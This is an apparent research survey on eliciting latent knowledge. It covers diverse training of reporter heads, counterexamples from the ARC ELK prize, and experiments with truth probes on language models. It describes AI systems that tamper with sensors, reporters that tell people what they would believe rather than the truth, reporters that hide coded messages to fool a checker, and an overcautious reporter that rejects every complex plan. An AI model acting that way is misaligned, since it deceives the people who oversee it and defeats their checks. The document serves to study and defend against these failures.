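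As with Redwood's measurement predictors, the predictor's internal state probably contains the information about the swap. A reporter is an extra output layer that uses this state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on plans simple enough that they are sure of the answer, including some with clumsy tampering, and hope it will also answer correctly about the plans they can't follow.

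### Two reporters that fit every training answer

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each use a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag".

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points, then gives the person's name for that place. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

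| Plan | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, and stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Simple, and the thief escapes | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Simple, with a photograph held in front of the camera | Diamond, with the photograph's edges showing | No | No |
| Complicated, with a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three kinds of plan, so a reporter that tells the truth and one that says what a person would conclude both fit every training answer. The truth is the intended feature, the person's conclusion is the shortcut, and the two are perfectly correlated in the training data.

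The human simulator is one kind of assertion-tracking reporter. Another kind repeats the claims in a text. Suppose a guard writes in a log that the diamond is safe, but the footage shows an empty pedestal. A reporter that repeats the log answers that the diamond is safe, while a person who sees both concludes that it is gone. People can label this case, so ordinary training data can rule out the reporter that repeats texts. Such labels can't rule out the human simulator, because it gives whatever answer the people labeling the data would give.

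### The procedure

Diverse training suggests a way to get both reporters instead of whichever one is easier to learn. A developer would:

1. freeze the predictor and attach two reporters to it
2. train both reporters on questions that people can answer, which serve as the source data
3. collect questions that people can't judge, and add a penalty such as ACE's that makes the reporters differ on some of them
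4. choose one of the reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published most of the known objections to methods like this. In early 2022 it offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals into families and describes cases in which they would fail.

Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately strict test, rejecting a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case, even an unlikely one, in which it fails. These counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would.

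### Whether training could find the translator

Training tends to find simple rules, and the human simulator may be much simpler than the translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to contain the predictor's version of every human concept it uses, and these versions can grow with no obvious limit as the predictor becomes larger and stranger.

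Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They believe in objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a constant speed. The predictor tracks every cell, so a translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and an object with a million cells needs a description about a million cells long. A simulation of the people can use the rule "moves diagonally at speed 1", which stays short however large the object is. If the objects are large enough, simulating people takes less information and less computation than translating.

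This is a serious problem for ordinary training, which would find only the simulator. It is less serious for diverse training, because one reporter can become the simulator while the penalty pushes the other toward a different rule. But for the other reporter to become the translator, the translator still has to be simpler than the other rules that would satisfy the penalty.

Suppose the human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe. If the translator takes 5,000, ordinary training will probably find it. If the translator takes 10,005, ordinary training will probably prefer the simulator, but adding a diversity penalty could lead it to the translator. If the translator takes 50,000, the penalty will probably fail, because training could satisfy it with an altered simulator. Adding 20 bits to the simulator's description is enough to specify about a million altered versions, such as one that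 answers as a person would but reverses the answer when a certain activation is high. All of them would be far simpler than the translator, and some would fit the training answers because the condition that changes their behavior never occurs in the training data.

The result depends on how simply the predictor represents the truth. If one neuron indicates whether the diamond is in the vault, a reporter can just use that neuron. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible, but note that much of what happens inside large language models has no short explanation yet. The predictor may also have learned to model people to predict the footage or text they produce. That would make the human simulator even simpler, but it would also put both features in the shared network, where two small output layers could extract them.

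Limiting the reporters' computation might favor the translator. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question. This advantage disappears if the predictor has, say, $10^{13}$ variables and the translator must read a large share of them. Christiano and colleagues still consider this approach more promising than limiting complexity, because they can't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make simulation slower than translation.

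Mistakes in the training answers also favor the human simulator, because it copies them and the translator doesn't. This matters less with two reporters, and a small number of mistakes would not stop the second from becoming a translator. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and the translator gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.01. Its average cross-entropy rises by only about 0.005, whereas if two reporters both answer "yes" with a probability of 0.99, ACE's penalty is about 4.6 for every question on which they should differ.

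Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest tried to get diverse reporters without a penalty, by giving each one a random subset of the predictor's activations. They hoped some subsets would be enough for translation but not for simulation. ARC replies that this fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation does. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations, simulation needs two others, and each subset leaves out 0.1% of all activations. About 37% of subsets would allow translation, but only 0.2% would prevent simulation, so fewer than one in 1,000 would do both. This objection doesn't apply to ACE or DivDis, which give both reporters every activation and compare their answers.

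### How often the reporters would differ

The unlabeled questions have to include enough plans on which the two reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which 1% of plans protect the diamond and another 1% tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. If people trust the footage, the direct translator and the human simulator disagree on the 1% of plans that tamper with the camera. A batch of 64, the size used in the ACE image experiments, would contain 0.64 such plans on average.

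A developer can raise the mix rate without knowing which plans involve tampering. The footage looks good for about 2% of plans, and half of those involve tampering. Keeping only the plans with good-looking footage raises the mix rate from 0.01 to 0.5.

That would work with ACE but not with the other two penalties. The human simulator answers "yes" for every plan that remains, so the mutual information between its answers and the second reporter's is already 0, and DivDis would not push the second reporter to answer differently. D-BAT would push the second reporter to answer "no" every time, including when the diamond is safe. ACE could require the two to disagree on up to half of the plans and require nothing on the rest.

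The unlabeled plans must also be ones whose outcomes the predictor models correctly. If the predictor makes the same mistake about a plan as people do, the translator will give the same wrong answer as the simulator, and that plan can't separate them.

### Reporters that differ for the wrong reason

One family of contest proposals rewarded reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. When the footage and actions are the same, the human simulator always gives the same answer, while the translator's answer still changes with what has happened to the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a person would consider possible, then uses some irrelevant detail of the state to pick one.

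For example, if a person would be unsure whether a plan involved tampering, this reporter might answer "safe" when a certain activation is positive and "stolen" when it is negative. People are certain about the training questions, so only one situation is possible, the activation has no effect, and the reporter fits all the training answers.

This counterexample defeats ACE in its usual form. Two such reporters could use the same activation in opposite ways and disagree confidently on every plan that people are unsure about, so their penalty would be close to 0. The correct pair would get a higher penalty, because the human simulator gives a probability of 0.5 on those plans, which adds 0.69 each time. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because a rule that depends on one activation works just as well on new plans. DivDis has the same weakness, since two reporters that use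 unrelated activations would give independent answers on the disputed plans.

Allowing disagreement in only one direction, as Daniels and colleagues did with the tampering data, makes random seeds less attractive. But a reporter could still learn the simple rule of answering "no" whenever a plan is too complicated for a person to follow. This rule also fits the training answers, because all the training plans are simple. Suppose 500 of 1,000 complicated plans with good footage involve tampering. The overcautious reporter rejects all 1,000, while the translator rejects only the 500 that involve tampering. If ACE requires 500 disagreements with the human simulator, both reporters have a penalty of 0.

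Many contest entrants tried to discourage random answers by rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. True answers should help much more than answers picked by an irrelevant detail. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its answers. It could pass on whatever the second system needs through its answers to questions that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC considers this harder for a reporter than using a random seed, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

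A reporter can also translate in most cases and simulate people in the rest. The predictor might make predictions in two quite different ways, one of which might be much easier to translate than the other. The simplest accurate reporter would then translate the easier one and simulate people for the other.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar mixture that saves time. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. A reporter that answers as early as possible can stop once it has established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. At the moment of tampering, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, though the theft itself is still uncertain, so the reporter answers "safe".

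ACE rules out a mixed reporter only if ACE requires more disagreements with the human simulator than that reporter has, so the developer would need to know the true mix rate fairly well. Still, a reporter that translates correctly on 300 of 500 tampered plans is better than a human simulator, which would miss all 500.

### Choosing without the right labels

Even if one of the reporters is the translator, someone has to identify it, and people can't label the plans on which the reporters disagree. Picking the reporter that answers "no" more often, as with the tampering data, would favor the overcautious reporter.

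People can create some of the missing labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the outcome. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person might think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would contradict the operator's label. An operator could also carry out complicated but honest plans, which would expose the overcautious reporter. A reporter that used a random seed to pick its answers whenever the observer was unsure would get about half of these cases wrong.

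But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws would pass. It would fail only when the system used something no person knows, such as an undiscovered property of transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory. Staged tampering therefore seems a good way to eliminate weaker candidates, but it can't separate the translator from the best human simulator.

A different test compares answers across many plans, so nobody needs to know the right answer for any single plan. In Christiano and colleagues' example, some plans repeatedly access one memory location. The predictor has learned that this leads to successful tampering 49% of the time, but people see no significance in it. The footage looks good for about half of these plans. When it does, people think tampering and real protection are equally likely, so the human simulator reports each for about 25% of the plans.

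The human simulator reports tampering in 25% of the plans and protection in 25%. If the two were independent, it would report both in $0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 6%, of the plans. It reports both in fewer than 1%, because a person who has found one explanation for the good footage doesn't need the other. The translator reports tampering in 49%, protection in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence would predict. A developer could therefore reject any reporter that reports the two together much less often than independence predicts.

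The objection is that a reporter can learn to remove the pattern. It could take the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that a person would find suspicious, and change some answers to cancel them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, though they aren't sure it would always take less computation than translating. The translator also might not look the most consistent, since people are sometimes wrong about what goes together.

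### Burns's argument that there are few candidates

Collin Burns, who helped develop a method for finding truth in language models without labels, is more optimistic. He argues that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. If "the diamond is in the vault" is true, "the diamond is not in the vault" must be false. A language model might represent what is true, what a person would say, and perhaps what a deceptive AI system would say, but there is little reason for it to represent what Bill Gates in particular would say about every statement.

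Burns proposes finding one feature with this structure, then looking for others that are uncorrelated with it, which is much like diverse training. He expects between two and eight candidates, and thinks even 1,024 would be manageable. To tell which candidate represents the truth and which represents what people would say, he suggests using questions that only the model can answer. On these, the feature for what a simulated person would say should give a probability near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0 or 1.

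*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* undermines the first part of the argument. It proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency test in Burns's method, contrast-consistent search. The test requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. For example, a classifier could assign probability 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for every question longer than ten words, and do the reverse for all other questions. These probabilities always add up to 1, but they depend only on the question's length. The paper also reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found a prominent feature other than knowledge.

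Burns could reply that a model is unlikely to make many such features prominent, so there would still be few serious candidates. That may be right, but it is an empirical claim about what models learn and doesn't follow from the logic of truth.

His way of choosing also fails in the case that matters most for the vault, a perfect fake. People shown one would confidently believe that the diamond is there, so the human simulator would be as confident as the translator. A reporter that used a random seed would be confident too.

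The number of candidates may matter less than Burns's argument suggests. Under Lee and colleagues' bound for labeling randomly chosen examples, choosing among eight candidates takes 47 labels and choosing among 1,024 takes 85, assuming a 0.5 gap in accuracy between the best two candidates and a 5% risk of error. The harder problem is getting any correct labels for the disputed questions.

### Debate between reporters

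When two reporters disagree, a person could ask them to defend their answers in a debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. One system might point out that a plan accesses the same memory location thousands of times and explain how this corrupts the camera's data. The judge might never have noticed this alone but could follow the explanation. The verdict would then provide the missing label.

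Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate and similar methods work as well as possible, gradient descent may discover useful facts with much less compute than any process that explains them to people. They compare a model that predicts the shapes of proteins with one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does, which could take far more compute to train. If a plan depends on knowledge that would take too much compute to explain, the judge has no good basis for a verdict.

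Debate also makes the shortcut more sophisticated, because a reporter trained on verdicts can learn to predict what a person would conclude after a debate. Those predictions fit the new labels as well as the truth does. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about contest proposals that extrapolate from a series of increasingly careful judges. If people supply the verdicts of the first five judges, a reporter might learn to predict the tenth judge's verdict instead of the truth, and some tampering could fool the tenth judge too.

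ARC concedes that simulating such well-informed people might be too slow or complex to learn, or that these people might be right about everything. Debate could therefore be enough in practice, even though it leaves the strict version of the problem unsolved. But debate can help only if one of the reporters is right, and if both answer according to random seeds, the judge will be choosing between two made-up answers.

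### Acting only when all reporters agree

The developer might not need to choose a reporter. Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to handle a powerful system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as a problem if any reported tampering. With one human simulator and one translator, this rule would reject every tampered plan and keep every safe one. Like Armstrong's conservative mix of rewards, the rule doesn't require knowing which candidate is right.

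They listen to a single alarm because a reporter trained in the ordinary way will probably fail by answering as a person would. A person would call the perfect fake a diamond, so a reporter that gives a different answer probably has information that people lack. They warn that this reasoning fails if the reporters are trained to be "diverse for diversity's sake". Diverse training does this, so it can lead reporters to raise alarms unrelated to tampering.

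Suppose ten reporters use unrelated random seeds, each rejects half of the plans that people can't judge, and a plan passes only if all ten accept it. Only one plan in 1,024 will pass, so a system that searches through 100,000 of these plans will be left with about 98. The rule would reject nearly every good plan, and the plans that pass would be no safer than the rest. If half of all the plans involve tampering, so will about 49 of the 98.

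Some contest entrants suggested keeping the reporters that agree best with the others. The Alignment Research Center objects that this helps only if the group already includes translators, and that getting even one would be most of the achievement. If nine reporters simulate people and one translates, selecting for agreement would discard the translator.

Christiano and colleagues would make their reporters different by varying the training data, the network architecture and the penalties on complexity and computation, without rewarding disagreement itself. This avoids false alarms from random seeds, but all the reporters might then be human simulators, just as Teney and colleagues' ordinary networks all learned the digit rule. Varying more than the networks' starting weights should help, but it may still not produce a translator if simulating people is much easier than translating.

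## Experiments in which truth competes with another feature in a language model

A diversity penalty can lead a second reporter to the truth only if truth is easier to learn than the other rules that satisfy the penalty. Nobody can measure this yet for a model with superhuman knowledge, but researchers can test it in existing language models. They train a classifier on data in which truth always coincides with another feature, then check which of the two the classifier follows on examples where they conflict.

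### Feature strength

In 2026, a researcher used an automated research system from Redwood Research to run such experiments on many pairs of features. In one experiment, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose, so a classifier could separate the two classes by language or by the presence of code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier separated them by language.

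The experiment covered 37 features, including emotional tone, capital letters, lying, and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). They formed 663 usable pairs. Each pair gave two contests, because the researcher could also train on English code and Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326. In each contest, the classifier was either a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with all its weights retrained, or a probe on the unchanged model's activations.

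The results fit a score much like the Elo rating in chess. Each feature $A$ gets a strength $s_A$, and the difference between two strengths predicts how firmly a classifier will follow one feature over the other:

$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here $d_{AB}$ is the average of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ over the test passages, where $p$ is the probability of the label that feature $A$ indicates. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the predicted value would be 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% for the label that fits the language. To check the scores, the researcher left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the other contests. These predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

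Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. One passage used to test lying against emotional tone attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Every sentence was false, but the fine-tuned model still classified the passage by its flat tone.

For probes, strength mostly reflects how far a feature shifts the model's average activations. Let $a$ be the average difference in activations between Spanish and English passages, and $b$ the difference between code and prose. A simple probe trained on Spanish code and English prose scores passages along the direction $a+b$. Spanish prose lies at $(a-b)/2$ from the midpoint of the two classes, so its score is

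$$(a+b)\cdot\frac{a-b}{2} = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2}{2}$$

If $a$ has length 3 and $b$ has length 1, the score is 4, and the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code.

In the same example, a second head could help by using $b$ alone. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, a probe along $b$ also separates the training classes, but it gives Spanish prose a score of −0.5 and so groups it with the English prose. A weak feature can therefore still be readable, but it separates the training classes by a smaller margin, so noise or a third feature can more easily take its place.

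Naming the wanted feature in the prompt is another way to supply the missing information. This usually moved the fine-tuned model toward that feature, and with a 27-billion-parameter model it worked even for lying. It barely affected the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage. The prompt evidently changed the model's answers much more than its representation of the text.

Examples that broke the correlation helped less with lying than with most features. The researcher added a third combination of features to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature. Across all pairs, the classifier then got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases, and the failures mostly involved safety-related features such as lying. This is discouraging for diverse training, because the classifier often failed to learn the intended rule even with direct evidence against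 the shortcut.

An AI system wrote most of the code, which nobody reviewed in detail, but the author worries most about the process that generated the passages. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The contests also used falsehoods that people can easily recognise, so they provide little evidence about truths that people would miss.

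### Searching for truth without labels

An older line of work tried to find truth by its logical structure instead of from labels, which other features might also fit. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from the activation for each "yes" statement, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

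The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions, training minimises the average of

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives both versions a probability of 0.5. Such a probe has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$.

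Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward "yes" or "no". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with wrongly answered questions to mislead one model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

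But the loss is the same for a perfect probe and one that gets every answer backwards, so the researchers reported the higher of the two possible accuracies on each test set. Even with only two candidates, the choice between them had to be based on something other than the loss.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proved that the loss does not favor truth over arbitrary features of the questions. What a probe learns therefore depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

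The paper's experiments tested this with movie reviews, which a probe had to classify as positive or negative. In the simplest experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes identified the added word perfectly instead.

The next experiment replaced the random word with the equally random opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review, which makes them the simplest kind of assertion-tracking reporter. However, the prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, which made her opinion a likely next word. The researchers also point out that the probe may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in both places.

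In a third version, the probe had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly about every topic except companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never gave her opinion on the text being classified. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. Almost half of them matched Alice's answers on texts about companies, while the others mostly gave the real topic. All of them did well on the remaining topics.

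That is nearly the result that diverse training aims for. Alice's answers and the truth agree on most topics, and where they conflict, the probes split into two groups. By contrast, Teney and colleagues' 32 ordinary networks all learned the digit. Chance was probably enough to split the probes because the two features were about equally prominent, which a developer can't count on.

The researchers were not convinced by Burns's reply that a model has only a few truth-like features and people could check them all. They expect a model that predicts internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as using the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most, so the consistency test seems to contribute little.

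### Models trained to be wrong on cue

A test that separates truth from what a model asserts is cleaner if the model is known to give both true and false answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so a model given "23 + 45 = 78" should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. In another dataset, Bob decides that one sentence contradicts another whenever the second contains a word such as "not".

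The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 such datasets, producing 96 quirky models. They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The correct answer and the model's answer always match in Alice's prompts but often conflict in Bob's.

The rule a probe learned depended on the layer it read. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts even when the model gave the wrong one. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A user can't see this difference in Alice's prompts, so Mallen and colleagues proposed a method for choosing a layer without Bob's data. It picks the first layer whose AUROC in Alice's prompts is at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the method picks the first layer that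 reaches 0.88.

The table shows how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's answers each probe recovered. 0% means the probe did no better at finding the correct answers than one trained on Bob's labels in his prompts, and 100% means it matched one trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. In the last column, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

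| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on "true" and "false" versions | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 81% | 68% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

On the hard questions, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Ordinary training with labels therefore produced a probe that tracked truth fairly well, provided that it read the right layer. CCS did worse, and training it on all the examples, including Bob's, cut its score from 54% to 15%. Diverse training relies mainly on unlabeled data from the conditions of use, but here adding such data worsened the results, presumably because it introduced other prominent differences that the probe could detect.

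A separate detector needed no labels for Bob's behavior. It compared the probes' outputs on a new prompt with their usual outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual the combination was. With the best probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector can flag that a model may not be giving its best answer, but it doesn't identify that answer.

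These results are encouraging, but the setup leaves out the hardest case. The model learned to give the correct answers in Alice's prompts, so it had to represent them. Mallen and colleagues note that a real model might never use a calculation that tracks the truth, only one that happens to agree with the truth on every question people can check.

### Whether one model contains both signals

Two reporters can read truth and assertion from the same model only if its activations contain both at the same time. Mallen and colleagues considered three possibilities before running their experiments. The model might represent each character's answers only when that character appears in the prompt. It might represent both characters' answers in every prompt. Or it might always represent the truth, or a typical character's view, and adjust its output to suit the prompt.

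The first possibility looks wrong for these models. A probe trained with the correct labels could read the truth from Bob's prompts almost as well as from Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.867. Probes trained on Bob's answers in his prompts did not simply switch to the model's output when the name changed to Alice, which suggests that Bob's answers were readable in Alice's prompts too.

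However, the evidence for Bob's signal is weaker than it looks because his rules are so simple. A probe that detects the word "not" can reproduce his answers even if the model doesn't represent what Bob thinks. By contrast, a person's conclusions about a complicated plan can't be predicted from one word in the text.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used statements that people in some past era believed but that are now known to be false. A probe that separated these from other false statements was nearly perpendicular to the probe for truth. If "people believed this" and "this is true" have separate directions, two small output layers could in principle each read one of them. According to the paper, though, its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

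*The Truth Was Never Gone* adds a case where two signals are certainly present. Its models had to report a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival, using one of two letters whose meanings changed on every trial. In one Mistral model, a probe read the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000, and another read which letter the rules called for with an AUROC of 0.975. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the first probe may have had the easy task of reading a stored copy.

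The same paper reports two probes that disagree in the way a developer would want. Both had an accuracy of 100% on held-out trials with allies. On the same trials with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the other 0.080. The researcher trained them with different versions of the instructions and no penalty for agreement. Both kinds of probe can therefore fit the source data, but the trials with allies could not be used to tell them apart.

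The choice of layer also matters here. In the models whose final-layer probes ranked the true bit backwards, probes trained the same way on earlier layers reached an AUROC of 1.000. Together with the results from the quirky models, this suggests an easy way to get two candidates by training one probe on a middle layer and another on the last. This would probably work only when the model computes the truth first and its answer later. A model that predicts a person's conclusion to make its own plans might compute both the truth and that conclusion in its middle layers.

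### Truth probes that follow the speaker

If both signals are present, a probe trained on simple facts could still track the wrong one when a speaker's beliefs conflict with the truth, as several studies from 2026 found. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested a Gemma model on prewritten conversations, including one in which a chatbot describes the powers of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's direction for factual statements stayed about the same for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so factual answers to those questions looked false.

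Disagreement from a user might have a similar effect. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truth probe trained on a model's first answers and then left unchanged while the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model ended up keeping, so the probe may be tracking what the model is going to assert.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false statements, especially when the true answer appeared under the same character's prompt as the false one. If the true and false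 answers had different prompts, a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which prompt preceded each answer.

To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three datasets in which truth conflicts with one other feature.

| Competing feature | How it conflicts with truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more likely |
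| A character's belief | The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, though she may not say so |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are (13) and [11] |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests and was also the best at separating the characters' true statements from their false ones.

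This success supports fixing the training data, when the developer can, rather than using diverse training. The new probe works because its data include examples that break at least one of the correlations. People could label those examples because they know what 7 plus 6 is. Developers can't use this fix when the competing feature is what people themselves would conclude.

### Eliciting answers without labels

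Unsupervised methods have improved considerably since CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set of labels $D$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, $I(D)$ is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to a sum both counting as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if it raises the score.

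Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones on a test of mathematical solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. Because truth conflicts with popular belief in TruthfulQA, this is good evidence that training can favor truth over what people commonly say. But the correct answers in TruthfulQA are also what well-informed people say, so a reporter that simulates an expert would pass this test too.

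The method also identified which of two blog posts had a male author 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. It failed when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't include that rule. The search can only find concepts that are already natural to the model.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on problems where another feature was more prominent than truth. The methods included CCS, a simpler relative of Wen and colleagues' search, and a probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers. In one test, they gave a model a right and a wrong solution to a math problem and added a line in which a professor endorses one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most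 methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation points and other punctuation to one of the solutions had a smaller effect, usually under 5 points.

A second test used political statements whose truth was uncorrelated with whether they were left-wing or right-wing. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers matching the political leaning better than the facts. An earlier remedy, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), adjusts the activations separately within clusters of similar examples to remove distracting features. Canavan and colleagues found that it made no appreciable difference when the professor's opinion was the distraction.

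The one exception in the political test was methods that combine many probes. Canavan and colleagues used up to 256 of the main directions in which the activations vary, each as a separate probe. One version weights the probes by how well they do on easy labeled examples, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. Another reverses any probe that mostly disagrees with the others, then weights them all equally. These combinations were sometimes more robust than a single probe, but they didn't solve the problem reliably.

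This is the closest published method to diverse training for truth. The main directions of variation are uncorrelated in the training data, which resembles the independence that DivDis rewards. But the method doesn't require each probe to fit the labeled examples, and it averages the probes instead of picking one. If 200 probes partly track the professor and 20 partly track the truth, their average can track the professor more closely than the truth.

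The study also casts doubt on Burns's suggestion of choosing a reporter by its confidence. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods scored both with similar confidence.

### The experiment still missing

No published study appears to have trained deliberately diverse reporters to separate what is true from what people say or would conclude. The studies of quirky models, role-play and elicitation trained probes one at a time, varied their random starting values, or combined directions already present. The tests of DivDis and ACE on language models concerned tampered measurements and negation words.

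A first experiment could use existing data. In the professor's version of the math problems, the features conflict about half the time and are independent, which is the best case for DivDis. The labeled source data could be 500 problems on which the professor is right, so that "this solution is correct" and "the professor agrees with this solution" both fit every label. Another 1,000 problems with random endorsements would serve as unlabeled target data. If the method works, one head should predict whether the solution is correct and the other whether the professor agrees with it, and checking a few solutions would show which is which. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar dataset of science and math questions, in which the user's preferred answer sometimes differs from the one the model gives when nobody states a preference.

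A success would still be far from a solution, because the professor's answer is written in the prompt and anyone can check the math. A harder version would remove the professor and use problems that people tend to get wrong in the same way. The second head would then have to predict an error that does not appear in the prompt. The researcher would keep the correct answers for scoring and withhold them from whoever chooses between the heads.

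## Modelling what people say and what is true as separate variables

The experiments with truth probes had to look for truth among the features that a language model had already learned. The Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), gives truth its own variable from the start. It is meant to explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. If its training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system takes as given only that someone wrote it. Whether the sentence is true is a latent variable, which the system has to infer because the data never show it directly. The truth of the sentence is one possible cause of someone writing it, and the writer's intentions are another.

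A developer could then ask one model both how likely people are to say something and how likely it is to be true. The first answer comes from an assertion-tracking reporter, and the second is meant to come from a truth-tracking reporter. The wording of the question selects the reporter, so the developer doesn't have to choose between unlabeled heads.

### Marking claims and facts

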